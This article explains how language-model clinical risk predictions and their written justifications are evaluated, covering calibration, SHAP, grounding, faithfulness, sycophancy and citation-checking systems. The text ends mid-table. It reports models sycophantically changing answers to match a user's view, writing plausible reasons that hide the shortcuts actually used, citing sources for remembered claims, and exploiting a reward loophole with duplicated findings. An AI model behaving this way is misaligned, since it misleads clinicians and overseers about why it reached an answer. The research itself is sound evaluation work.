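# Sycophancy and justification quality in language-model clinical predictions, compared with structured multi-agent reasoning

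## What a clinical prediction and its justification are

A clinical prediction is an estimate of how likely it is that a patient has a disease now, or will have some event later, such as a stroke, a return to the hospital or death. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that statisticians traditionally built the formulas for such estimates by regression, and that developers increasingly use more flexible machine-learning methods. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can now make these predictions too. Unlike a regression formula, a language model can also give a justification, which is the answer it writes in ordinary sentences when asked, for example, why it predicts that a patient will die.

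A justification can be wrong even when the prediction is right. It may cite a finding that nobody recorded, or real findings that had no effect on the prediction. It may also be biased toward what the doctor who asked already believes. Some developers hope to do better by dividing a case among several instances of a language model, each with a set task such as reading the data or checking guidelines. Experiments are needed to determine whether this produces more trustworthy output than a single model writing in one go, and their results are easy to misread without a few definitions.

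### The prediction and how to judge it

Death in the hospital is a standard test case for prediction in intensive care. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 2,353 intensive-care stays from a public database; 191 of the patients, or 8.1%, died before discharge. The input was data the hospital recorded in the first 24 hours: age and sex, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values, and scores for the patient's level of consciousness. Other systems also read doctors' and nurses' free-text notes. Real records are often missing many values. In the test data that Zhu and colleagues prepared for their language model, lactate was missing from 81.5% of the rows. The output is the estimated probability of death, a number between 0 and 1.

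An invented 74-year-old patient had a lowest oxygen saturation of 86% in the first day, well below the healthy range. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys struggle, was 46 mg/dL. Lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, was 4.8 mmol/L, and the respiratory rate was 28 breaths a minute. A model gives this patient a 0.42 risk of dying in the hospital. The patient's values are plausible. In the cohort of Zhu and colleagues, the patients who died had an average age of 73, compared with 62.5 for the survivors. They also had higher average urea nitrogen (35 versus 24), lactate (4.9 versus 2.0) and respiratory rate (22 versus 19).

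Nobody can tell from one patient whether 0.42 is a good estimate of the risk of death, because that patient will either die or not. Researchers therefore judge the model over many patients, mainly by two criteria.

One is ranking. Pick at random a patient who died and a patient who survived. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Zhu and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and it reached 0.855, so it put roughly 86 pairs out of 100 in the right order. (Language models can rank well without training on the task: on other data, *MedJev* (2026) reports 0.926 for in-hospital death.)

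AUROC depends only on the order of patients' predicted risks, so dividing every risk by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, leaves it unchanged. The invented patient's risk would fall to 0.0042, which no doctor would act on, but the patient would still rank above the same people.

Checking calibration reveals that error. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 0.42 risk of death, about 42 in 100 die. Two models can rank patients equally well but differ greatly in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a British comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on 2 million patients. The formulas had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The one with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would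 have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for blood clots in the deep veins and finds that they gave the same individuals different risks, although their AUROCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. The explanation for a patient's predicted risk of 0.42 therefore depends partly on the patient and partly on which model was used. AUROC and calibration don't help explain the model's contribution, because they compare predictions with outcomes and don't assess the reasons for the predictions.

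### Whose reasoning a justification describes

Published systems combine predictions with written reasons in three ways, and a sentence such as "the risk is high because lactate is 4.8" means something different in each.

**A language model makes a prediction and justifies it.** The justification is presented as a description of the model's own reasoning. A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before, so reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, and sometimes they almost entirely determine it. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to predict in-hospital death for 3,228 intensive-care patients and took the risk from the probability that the model assigned to the answer. When the models answered straight away, their confidence in the likelier outcome ranged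 from 0.5 to 1. When one of them, gpt-oss-120b, wrote out its reasons first, its confidence was at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 71.7% of cases its reasoning had ended with a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer then repeated.

Scores like that are no use for deciding which patient to see first. Jang and colleagues therefore trained a model to write one case for death and one for survival, without giving a verdict, and then read off the probability. They class the result as a score that the reasoning explains. That seems a little generous, because the reasons were in the model's context when it answered, so it could have used them, but it would take a separate test to show whether it did so rather than using something else in the record.

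Zhu and colleagues used one model to explain another model's score. XGBoost produced the probability, and a small language model received the patient's data and that probability and wrote an explanation. This justification is presented as XGBoost's reasoning, but the language model never saw XGBoost's decision trees. It can only give the reasons that medical knowledge suggests should lead to a high score, which may or may not match what the trees computed. Zhu and colleagues also had a chain of four agents explain the same scores. (An agent is an instance of a language model with a set role, input and output in a larger system.) These agents were also explaining XGBoost's reasoning without seeing its trees.

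**Several agents write evidence summaries, and a final step turns them into a prediction.** *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes such a system for predicting death and readmission, in which separate analyst agents read a case alongside examples of similar patients. An evidence summary describes the patient. It becomes a claim about reasoning only when someone shows it to a doctor as the reason for the prediction. That claim is about the final step, which may have ignored much of what was in the summaries.

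A simpler model can make the final prediction from evidence that a language model writes. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) used a single language model to write short pieces of evidence from a patient's notes. A much simpler model then scored each piece separately, averaged the scores and added the average to a starting value set by how common the disease is. Because the pieces don't interact, a reader can see how much each one raised or lowered the predicted risk. The scores don't show whether the evidence is true, though, and the language model may have made it up.

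Jang and colleagues are stricter, saying that in most such combined systems the text is an input to the score or a by-product of it, not an explanation. This is a fair warning against calling such text an explanation. But an input whose effect can be measured, as in the design of McInerney and colleagues, is arguably better documented than a fluent explanation whose effect is unknown.

### Feature attribution

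For a conventional model such as XGBoost, feature attribution methods estimate numerically how much each input contributed to a prediction. The best known is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on an idea from game theory about how to divide a jointly earned sum.

SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average prediction when it knows nothing about the patient. Each feature then receives a contribution, positive or negative, and the base value plus all the contributions equals the prediction. Suppose a toy model uses only three of the invented patient's values, and its average prediction is 0.08:

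0.08 (base) + 0.06 (age) + 0.11 (oxygen saturation) + 0.17 (lactate) = 0.42

SHAP calculates the three contributions by revealing the features to the model one at a time and recording how much the prediction changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order. In this toy model, low oxygen alone adds 0.06 and high lactate alone adds 0.12, but the two together add 0.28 because each is worse when the other is present. If oxygen comes first, it gets 0.06 and lactate gets the remaining 0.22. If lactate comes first, it gets 0.12 and oxygen gets 0.16. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.11 for oxygen and 0.17 for lactate. Age adds 0.06 in every order. Three features have only six orders, but with dozens of features the exact calculation is infeasible for most models, so the software approximates it.

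The sum is less objective than it looks, because revealing a feature requires deciding what the model assumes while that feature is hidden, and this choice of reference changes the answer. An age of 74 raises the invented patient's risk when the reference is all intensive-care patients, but it would contribute almost nothing if the reference were other patients in their seventies. Other methods require other choices, such as the reference patient in Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from that patient to the actual one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the explanations often ranked the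 features differently.

They also warn against reading attributions as causes. A contribution of 0.17 from lactate describes the model's arithmetic relative to a reference. It does not mean that a drug that lowered lactate would cut the patient's risk of death by 17 percentage points. The contribution still describes the model that made the prediction, which can't be said of a language model's guess at the same contribution. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the features with the most influence on XGBoost were age, lowest oxygen saturation, urea nitrogen, lactate and respiratory rate. The written explanations can be compared with this list.

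### Grounding, faithfulness, plausibility and sycophancy

**Grounding** means that the cited findings are in the patient's record and support what the justification says about them. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) asked language models to find evidence for suspected diagnoses in hospital notes and had radiologists check the results. For one patient with suspected demyelination, a loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibers, Flan-T5 cited degeneration of the nerve fibers and numbness and tingling in the arms and legs as evidence. None of these findings were in the notes, but a hurried reader would accept them because they fit the diagnosis.

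**Faithfulness** means that the stated reasons are the ones that actually moved the prediction. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, give a worked case from a medical exam question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini listed five concepts behind its answer, among them the heart defect and the mother's substance use. When the researchers deleted the heart defect from the question, the answer changed. When they deleted the mother's substance use, it did not. That reason was well grounded, and the answer did not depend on it. (A deletion test has its limits: if either of two findings would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing although the model may have used both.)

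A justification has **plausibility** if a reader finds it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines plausibility as coherence with human reasoning, which varies from person to person. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept a justification that a doctor would immediately see is flawed. A plausibility rating therefore means little without knowing who gave it.

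**Sycophancy** means changing an answer, or the reasons for it, to agree with an opinion in the prompt without new evidence. If a doctor writes that the invented patient's saturation of 86% came from a sensor that had slipped off the finger, a model is right to lower its estimate, because that is new evidence. Lowering it because the doctor writes only "I think this patient will be fine" is sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts only *inappropriate* agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

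Each of the four can hold or fail without the others. The cases below, all invented, concern the 74-year-old patient.

| The model writes | What really happened | Grounded | Faithful | Plausible | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lactate is 4.8 and saturation fell to 86%." | With both values deleted, the risk is still 0.42 | yes | no | yes | no |
| "The patient has heart failure." | A note rules out heart failure; the model misread it and raised the risk | no | yes | yes | no |
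| "The admission was on a Tuesday." | True, and the model had picked up a chance pattern in its training data | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Urea nitrogen is 46, so the risk is 0.70." | The doctor had written "I think this patient is dying"; without that line the risk is 0.42 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "You expect a death, so the risk is 0.70." | The same | cites no finding | yes | no | yes |

In practice, these properties are not independent. Herrewijnen and colleagues name sycophancy as one source of plausibility, since people readily accept an explanation that matches what they already thought. This makes the fourth row the dangerous one, because the doctor gets a true laboratory value, a sensible-sounding argument and a numerical prediction that repeats his own opinion.

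A careful reader can find only some of the faults in the table. A doctor can check grounding against the record, and plausibility is by definition the reader's own judgment. But a reader can't tell from the text whether a justification like the one in the first row is faithful, or detect the fault in the fourth row. Someone has to change the input and run the model again to check for these. On faithfulness, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a checklist can verify what a model stated, but that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

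Papers use "faithful" in different senses. Ahsan and colleagues call a summary "faithful" when it is true to the patient's record, which is grounding. A year later, McInerney and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, use the word for the actual effect of a piece of evidence on the prediction. A paper that reports high "faithfulness" may have measured either, so the reader has to check its methods.

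### The findings of 2023

Most of these worries come from three 2023 papers, none of them about clinical prediction. Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

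Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at various points and asked it to answer. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier, mostly grade-school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the answer was already determined before the model wrote any reasoning. How much the stated reasoning affects the answer therefore depends on the task. Later work with similar interventions, such as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), still finds that models often write their reasoning after the answer is determined.

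The third paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examined agreement with users in five assistants trained using human ratings of their responses. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27%. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. They concluded that human ratings were probably part of the cause of the assistants' sycophancy.

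Sycophancy in language models is well established, but the explanation that it comes from human preferences for agreeable responses now has somewhat weaker support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favored the more agreeable response by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often most clearly when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In their experiments, placing a description of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement the most, by an average of about 7 points across 14 models.

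## Checking that the cited evidence is in the record

Of these four properties, grounding is the easiest to check, because the justification can be compared with the patient's record. The usual procedure requires the model to support every reason with a word-for-word quotation and the identifier of its source. A program then looks for the quotation in that source, and a person or a second language model judges whether the reason follows from the quotation without adding facts. Any reason that fails either check is flagged for the doctor.

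### Finding the quotation in the record

Models don't always supply the quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 questions from guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a quotation after every claim. Most models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but three smaller ones did so for only 36% to 57%. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a summary without citations. Unquoted claims have to count as failures, or a model could improve its score by quoting less.

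The matching program has to allow for differences in spacing and capital letters, but this can let errors through. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rule. Its program puts both texts in lower case, slides the quotation along the note and, at the best position, counts the characters that match in order. The quotation passes if at least 90% of its characters match. One quotation in the paper reads "Creatinine on admission was 3.8 from baseline 2.5-3.3." If 3.8 were changed to 8.8, 53 of the 54 characters would still match, and the false value would pass with a score of 98. A quotation can also match perfectly but mislead because it starts one word late, as when "evidence of pneumonia" is quoted from a note that reads "no evidence of pneumonia".

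Numbers from tables need a different rule. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, built a system that lists the test, visit and value behind each prediction. A value passes if

|cited − recorded| ≤ max(0.5, 0.05 × |recorded|)

Of 70,246 cited values, 4 failed, so the system almost never invented a number. But the rule is loose for tests with small values. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, could be 6.8% in the record and 7.2% in the justification and still pass, although the study's threshold for good control is 7%. Palacios and colleagues call the result "a check on transcription rather than on clinical judgment".

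Some records contain only coded events, with no sentences to quote. For these, Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, use a program to compare the words of each cited finding with the descriptions of the patient's events. The two must agree on direction (high or low), negation, family history and distinctive words, so "acute on chronic heart failure" in the record can't support "acute on chronic renal failure". The program wrongly rejects "kidney failure" when the record has "renal failure", and it wrongly accepts the bare word "sodium" when the record has low sodium, although the word alone is of no use to a doctor.

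By this measure, 58% of the findings their model cited had no match in the record. Rewarding the model for supported findings lowered that to 44%. An early version of the reward had a loophole that gave responses with ten or more duplicated findings about four times the reward of responses with fewer than three. Shin and Kim also found that untrained models could score well by copying from the record while their predictions were barely better than guessing, so a high grounding score is not evidence that a prediction is good.

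The quotation must also come from the right place in the record, because a plain text search would match a lactate of 4.8 from a hospital stay two years ago. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if the evidence belongs to the right patient and hospital stay and fits the claim's timing.

### Judging whether the reason follows

A genuine quotation may support only part of the claim it is attached to. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had full support for 78.3%. In most failures, the model added details that were not in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quoted recommendation did not include a start time. Less often, a model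 changed "should" to "must", extended advice for one group of patients to everyone, or presented an association as a cause.

A second model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found support for most of these additions, which raised the figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low score therefore mainly reflects incomplete quotation, which makes it harder for a doctor to check a claim quickly but is much less worrying than fabrication.

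A language model made these judgments too. Two human annotators labeled 70 cases without seeing the model's judgments, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper. Guidelines are also tidier than hospital notes, so the model may do worse on patient records.

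### True quotations, chosen one-sidedly

Suppose the invented 74-year-old's lactate was 4.8 on arrival and 1.6 six hours later, after fluids. A justification that quotes only the first value passes every step so far, because the quoted value is in the record, it comes from the right patient on the right day, and high lactate does suggest a higher risk of death.

To catch an omission, someone has to decide what the justification should have included. *CliniCARE-Bench* scores coverage, the share of a case's required sources that the system looked up, separately from citation accuracy. This takes a list of required sources for every case, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 suspected omissions from machine-written hospital summaries. Both confirmed 71, and only one confirmed another 70.

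Selected evidence can mislead specialists too. Palacios and colleagues gave two pediatric endocrinologists the cited values and reasoning for 63 cases, hid the predicted probability, and asked which prediction the reasoning supported. The system had been wrong in 31 of them. In 29 of those 31, at least one specialist reached the same wrong answer, and in 24 both did. The specialists might have done better with the full record, but the values they saw were almost certainly accurate and did not reveal the error.

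### How EviGen works

Li and colleagues built EviGen, a system that combines quotation, matching and flagging. They tested it on predicting death within a year of leaving the hospital, and on predicting autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the records of very young children. The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so nobody could check a justification by rereading everything.

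The first part of EviGen predicts the outcome. It splits the notes into 200-token passages and represents the meaning of each passage and diagnosis code as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then searches them with eight or twelve learned queries, which are vectors adjusted during training so that the passages they fetch help predict the outcome. Ordinary retrieval searches with a question someone has written, such as one about organ failure. Only the queries that suit a patient's history are active, and each fetches the four most similar passages or codes. A small network uses these to calculate a probability, and Integrated Gradients estimates how much each passage or code raised or lowered that probability.

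A language model then receives the probability and the top-ranked passages. For each passage, it writes a short summary, a quotation with the note's identifier, a reason and the attribution score. It ends with a paragraph that combines the reasons.

The last part is a verifier, a small language model that reads the result step by step and flags likely errors. Li and colleagues trained it on justifications that another model had deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing a number or moving a citation to a different note. It detects these planted errors very well, with an AUROC of 0.978, but is much weaker on errors that arise naturally. When the researchers generated ten justifications for each of 300 patients and ranked them by the verifier's score, the lowest-ranked passed a separate check of their reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the others, and the top-ranked did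 no better than the third-ranked.

In their published example, the verifier flagged one step, "declining exercise tolerance", because the quotation mentioned only changes in weight. It passed the other 26. One of the summaries it passed lists stage IV kidney disease next to a quotation that contains only creatinine values. Another lists atrial fibrillation next to a quotation about a pacemaker and a blood thinner. The verifier also reads the longer passages, which may well mention both diagnoses, but a doctor who reads only the report can't confirm either.

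### The 22 checks

To compare EviGen with other methods, Li and colleagues had each one write justifications with exactly five reasons. Each reason faces four checks:

- The identifier belongs to a real note in the patient's record.
- The quotation matches that note.
- The reason follows from the quotation.
- The reason adds no facts to it.

Two more checks test whether the closing paragraph follows from the five reasons and uses nothing else. A justification must pass all 22 checks. A program does the matching, and GPT-4o judges the reasoning without seeing the patient's record. Li and colleagues call the result "faithfulness", but it measures grounding.

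When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the mortality justifications, 6.1% passed if it read the full record, 13.7% if it read passages from ordinary retrieval, and 58.8% with EviGen. A justification had to pass all 22 checks, which magnifies the differences. If the checks were independent and equally hard, these rates would correspond to passing about 88%, 91% and 98% of individual checks.

Most of the gain came from more accurate copying. The share of justifications whose five citations all matched the record rose from 9.0% with the full record to 72.6% with EviGen. Among those, the share with sound reasoning rose only from 67.5% to 81.0%. Newer models might gain less, since Zhang and colleagues found that several quote almost perfectly, though from much shorter texts. EviGen had the highest joint pass rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three prediction tasks. The exception was GPT-4o-mini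 on ADHD, where the rate was 68.7% with ordinary retrieval and 60.8% with EviGen.

### Better evidence or a better layout?

EviGen changes both which passages the model sees and how it writes about them. Li and colleagues separated these two changes in a two-by-two experiment on the mortality task. The model received five passages, chosen either by similarity to fixed questions or by Integrated Gradients. It then either wrote freely from the combined text or used EviGen's scaffold, which ties each reason to one ranked passage and its score. The predicted probability, length limit and required output format were the same in all four conditions.

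The table gives the percentage of justifications that passed all 22 checks. Its first column is for the ordinary retrieval method from the main comparison, which was not part of the experiment.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Similar passages, free writing | Attributed passages, free writing | Similar passages, scaffold | Attributed passages, scaffold (EviGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 34.1 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
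| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 27.6 | 36.7 | 50.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 47.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.0 | 47.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 64.6 |

On average, the scaffold added 9.7 to 21.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and choosing passages by attribution added another 3.4 to 11.6. The scaffold added more than choosing passages by attribution did for all four models, though only slightly more for Llama-3.1-8B.

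The first two columns both use passages chosen by similarity and no scaffold. However, ordinary retrieval supplied up to 32 passages and codes and left the model to make its own prediction, whereas the experiment supplied five passages and a ready-made probability. That change raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate by 20 points and lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by 26. Perhaps the smaller model had trouble with the longer text, while the larger one benefited from having more to quote. With Llama-3.1-70B, EviGen's improvement is therefore 28.7 points over the experiment's own baseline but only 2.6 over ordinary retrieval.

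Comparisons of differently formatted systems are likely to show effects of this size. Suppose a chain of agents hands on separate findings, each with its source, while a single model reads the whole chart and writes a paragraph. If the agents' pass rate is 20 points higher, the layout alone could explain the difference. A fair test gives both systems the same passages and the same probability to explain, asks for the same form of output, and varies only whether one model or several do the work.

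Li and colleagues also ran a small pilot on whether readers like the result. Seven medical students rated three formats for the same 20 patients. EviGen's reports averaged 3.49 out of 5, ordinary free-form explanations 3.34, and the bare passages with their scores 2.71. Six of the seven preferred EviGen overall, but they trusted it hardly more than the free-form text (3.12 versus 3.10) and found it harder to use. The students had no access to the records and had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine. The pilot therefore can't tell us whether quotations help a reader catch mistakes, which is the main reason for having them. (What such ratings are worth in general is a separate question.)

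### VERDICT: reasons from a logic solver

In EviGen, a language model writes the reasons after another model has computed the score. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial and takes its reasons from the computation itself. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula and looks up the patient's value for each condition. It marks each value as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.

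A program called a solver then makes the decision by checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Its trace shows how the decision followed from the values. A second calculation finds the smallest change to the patient's data that would reverse the decision. For example, if a trial accepts only stage IV cancer and the patient has stage III, the stage is the reason for the rejection, and changing it to IV would make the patient eligible. A language model puts these results into sentences.

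The solver guarantees that the reasons produced the decision, but only within the formula. The language model can still misread the criteria or the record. VERDICT's decisions differed from the official labels in 59 of 363 test cases. Misread criteria caused 10 of these differences, and 31 arose because VERDICT treated missing information differently from the people who made the labels.

The researchers also edited patients' records so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied. Matchers that relied on a language model alone then changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. VERDICT, which reprocesses the edited text from scratch, did so in 84.3%. That figure is uncertain, because a clinician who audited 15 of the edits made for VERDICT considered only 7 of them valid.

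One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two language-model matchers, on 16 cases each, without knowing which system wrote which explanation. The clinician preferred VERDICT to the first matcher in 13 cases and called 3 ties. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT in 11 cases and the matcher in 3, and called 2 ties. VERDICT's largest advantage over the first matcher was in showing what was unresolved and what could change the decision, where it scored 5.00 out of 5 and the matcher scored 3.12. These results are encouraging, but they reflect one person's opinion of a few dozen explanations, and the patient records were synthetic.

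VERDICT also depends on trials having written entry criteria. There are no equivalent written rules for predicting which intensive-care patients will die, so a solver would have nothing to apply. These predictions still have to rely on quotations.

### Real quotations that had no effect

A quotation can pass all these checks without having influenced the prediction. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this in general question answering. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have answered from memory.

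This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model. The rate rose when the false date was further from the true one, so the exact figures depend on the test. Most of the models cited sources for remembered claims about as often as for claims taken from the passages. Programs that check whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from those taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking a passage that seems to agree with an answer they already have. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and reports that training models to answer correctly did not help.

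The same can happen in clinical prediction. Shin and Kim hid the events that their model had cited and reran it on 2,062 cases. The prediction changed in 0.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% when they hid the same number of uncited events. The model also had a compressed summary of the whole record, which may have contained the hidden events, so this doesn't prove that the cited events were irrelevant. But it gives no sign that they mattered more than the others. Jang and colleagues got a different result with another system. Its predictions changed far more when they erased the measurements it had cited than when they erased others at random.

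EviGen's cited passages are more likely than most systems' to have influenced the prediction, because the predictor's own attributions select them. With only the five top-ranked passages, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.868, compared with its usual 0.871 and with 0.661 for five passages chosen by similarity. The written reasons are less certain to reflect what drove the prediction, because each attribution score belongs to a whole 200-token passage and the language model chooses which sentence to quote from it. The model is also instructed to argue in the same direction as the score. If a passage raised the predicted risk because it mentioned hospice care, the model could quote a sentence about diabetes from the same passage, explain correctly that diabetes increases the risk of death, and pass all 22 checks.

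## Testing whether the stated reasons moved the prediction

Checking quotations can't solve the hospice problem because it doesn't involve rerunning the predictor with a changed input. If a justification gives high lactate as the main reason, the predictor should give the same patient a lower risk when the lactate is normal.

Suppose the justification for the invented 74-year-old reads "The risk is high mainly because lactate is 4.8." A researcher changes the lactate to a normal 1.0, leaving the rest of the record alone, and the predicted risk goes from 0.42 to 0.41. She then restores the lactate and changes the age, which the justification did not mention, from 74 to 45, and the predicted risk falls to 0.24. The model appears to have relied on age but cited lactate, although the lactate result could have another explanation, discussed below.

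Researchers apply the same idea to a model's written reasoning by deleting or corrupting a step. They also apply it to the prompt by planting a hint and checking whether the justification mentions it. All of these tests are simple to run, but their results are easy to misinterpret.

### Changing a fact about the patient

The lactate experiment is a counterfactual edit, which changes one fact and holds the rest fixed. Even in an edit this simple, design choices can determine the result.

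The researcher can delete a value or replace it. Deleting a lactate may itself give the model information, because doctors tend to order the test when they are worried. Replacing a value means choosing a new one, and bigger changes tend to have bigger effects. Lowering the patient's age by 29 years is drastic, and lowering it from 74 to 70 might have moved the risk by only 0.02. One reasonable rule is to set each finding to its average among survivors, which in the cohort of Zhu and colleagues would mean an age of 62.5 and a lactate of 2.0.

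She also has to decide what counts as a change. Many studies use the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. The flip rate suits multiple-choice questions but is too coarse for predicted risks. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model predicts survival whether the risk of death is 0.42, 0.41 or 0.24, so neither edit counts as a flip.

The least obvious problem is noise, because a model's answers can vary between identical runs. Bolla and colleagues took 150 medical exam questions, including the case of the newborn with a heart defect, and deleted the concepts that six models had cited. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% versus 21.2%), and they had more effect on questions where the model's answers had varied across ten identical runs.

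Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct and consistent answers through shortcuts, then hide the shortcuts behind plausible reasons. But some of the changes in answers may be due to chance. A model that wavers between two answers will often switch when asked again, whatever was deleted, and this test attributes every switch to the deleted concept. In the published example about the newborn, two of those concepts were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are conclusions about the baby that don't appear in the case as printed, and if there was nothing to delete, the answer changed by chance.

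As a rough control in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini also reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. The table shows how often each change altered the answer.

| Model | Deleting a cited concept | Rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
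| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, rewording altered the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. (Not every rewording was harmless. One seems to have reduced a small jaw and a cleft palate to "distinct facial features".)

This control also weakens a finding about bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave the same six models what appear to be the same 150 questions, adding an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Rewording alone changed it 22.5% of the time on average, so the 20.3% is not evidence that race or sex made the difference.

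A sound test therefore runs the unedited case several times to measure the noise, makes an irrelevant edit of about the same length as the relevant one, and reports how much further the relevant edit moves the prediction than the irrelevant one does. Shin and Kim used this kind of control by hiding uncited events as well as cited ones.

### Comparing each fact's effect with how often explanations cite it

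In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual edits to score how faithful a model's explanations are. For each fact in a question, which they call a concept, they estimate how strongly it affects the answer and how often the explanations cite it. The score is higher when these two estimates agree more closely.

The causal effect (CE) of a concept compares the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit:

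CE = average over edits of Σ P_edited(y) × ln[P_edited(y) / P_original(y)]

The sum over all possible answers y is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the edit doesn't change the probabilities.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is a citation rate:

EE = average share of explanations that cite the concept, over the original question and its edited versions

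Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in the question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. A score of 0 means CE and EE are uncorrelated, and a negative score means the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

For the invented patient, the possible answers are death and survival. Setting lactate to normal gives CE = 0.41 × ln(0.41/0.42) + 0.59 × ln(0.59/0.58) = 0.0002. Suppose the researcher also edits two more findings and collects many justifications:

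| Fact | Risk after the edit | CE | EE |
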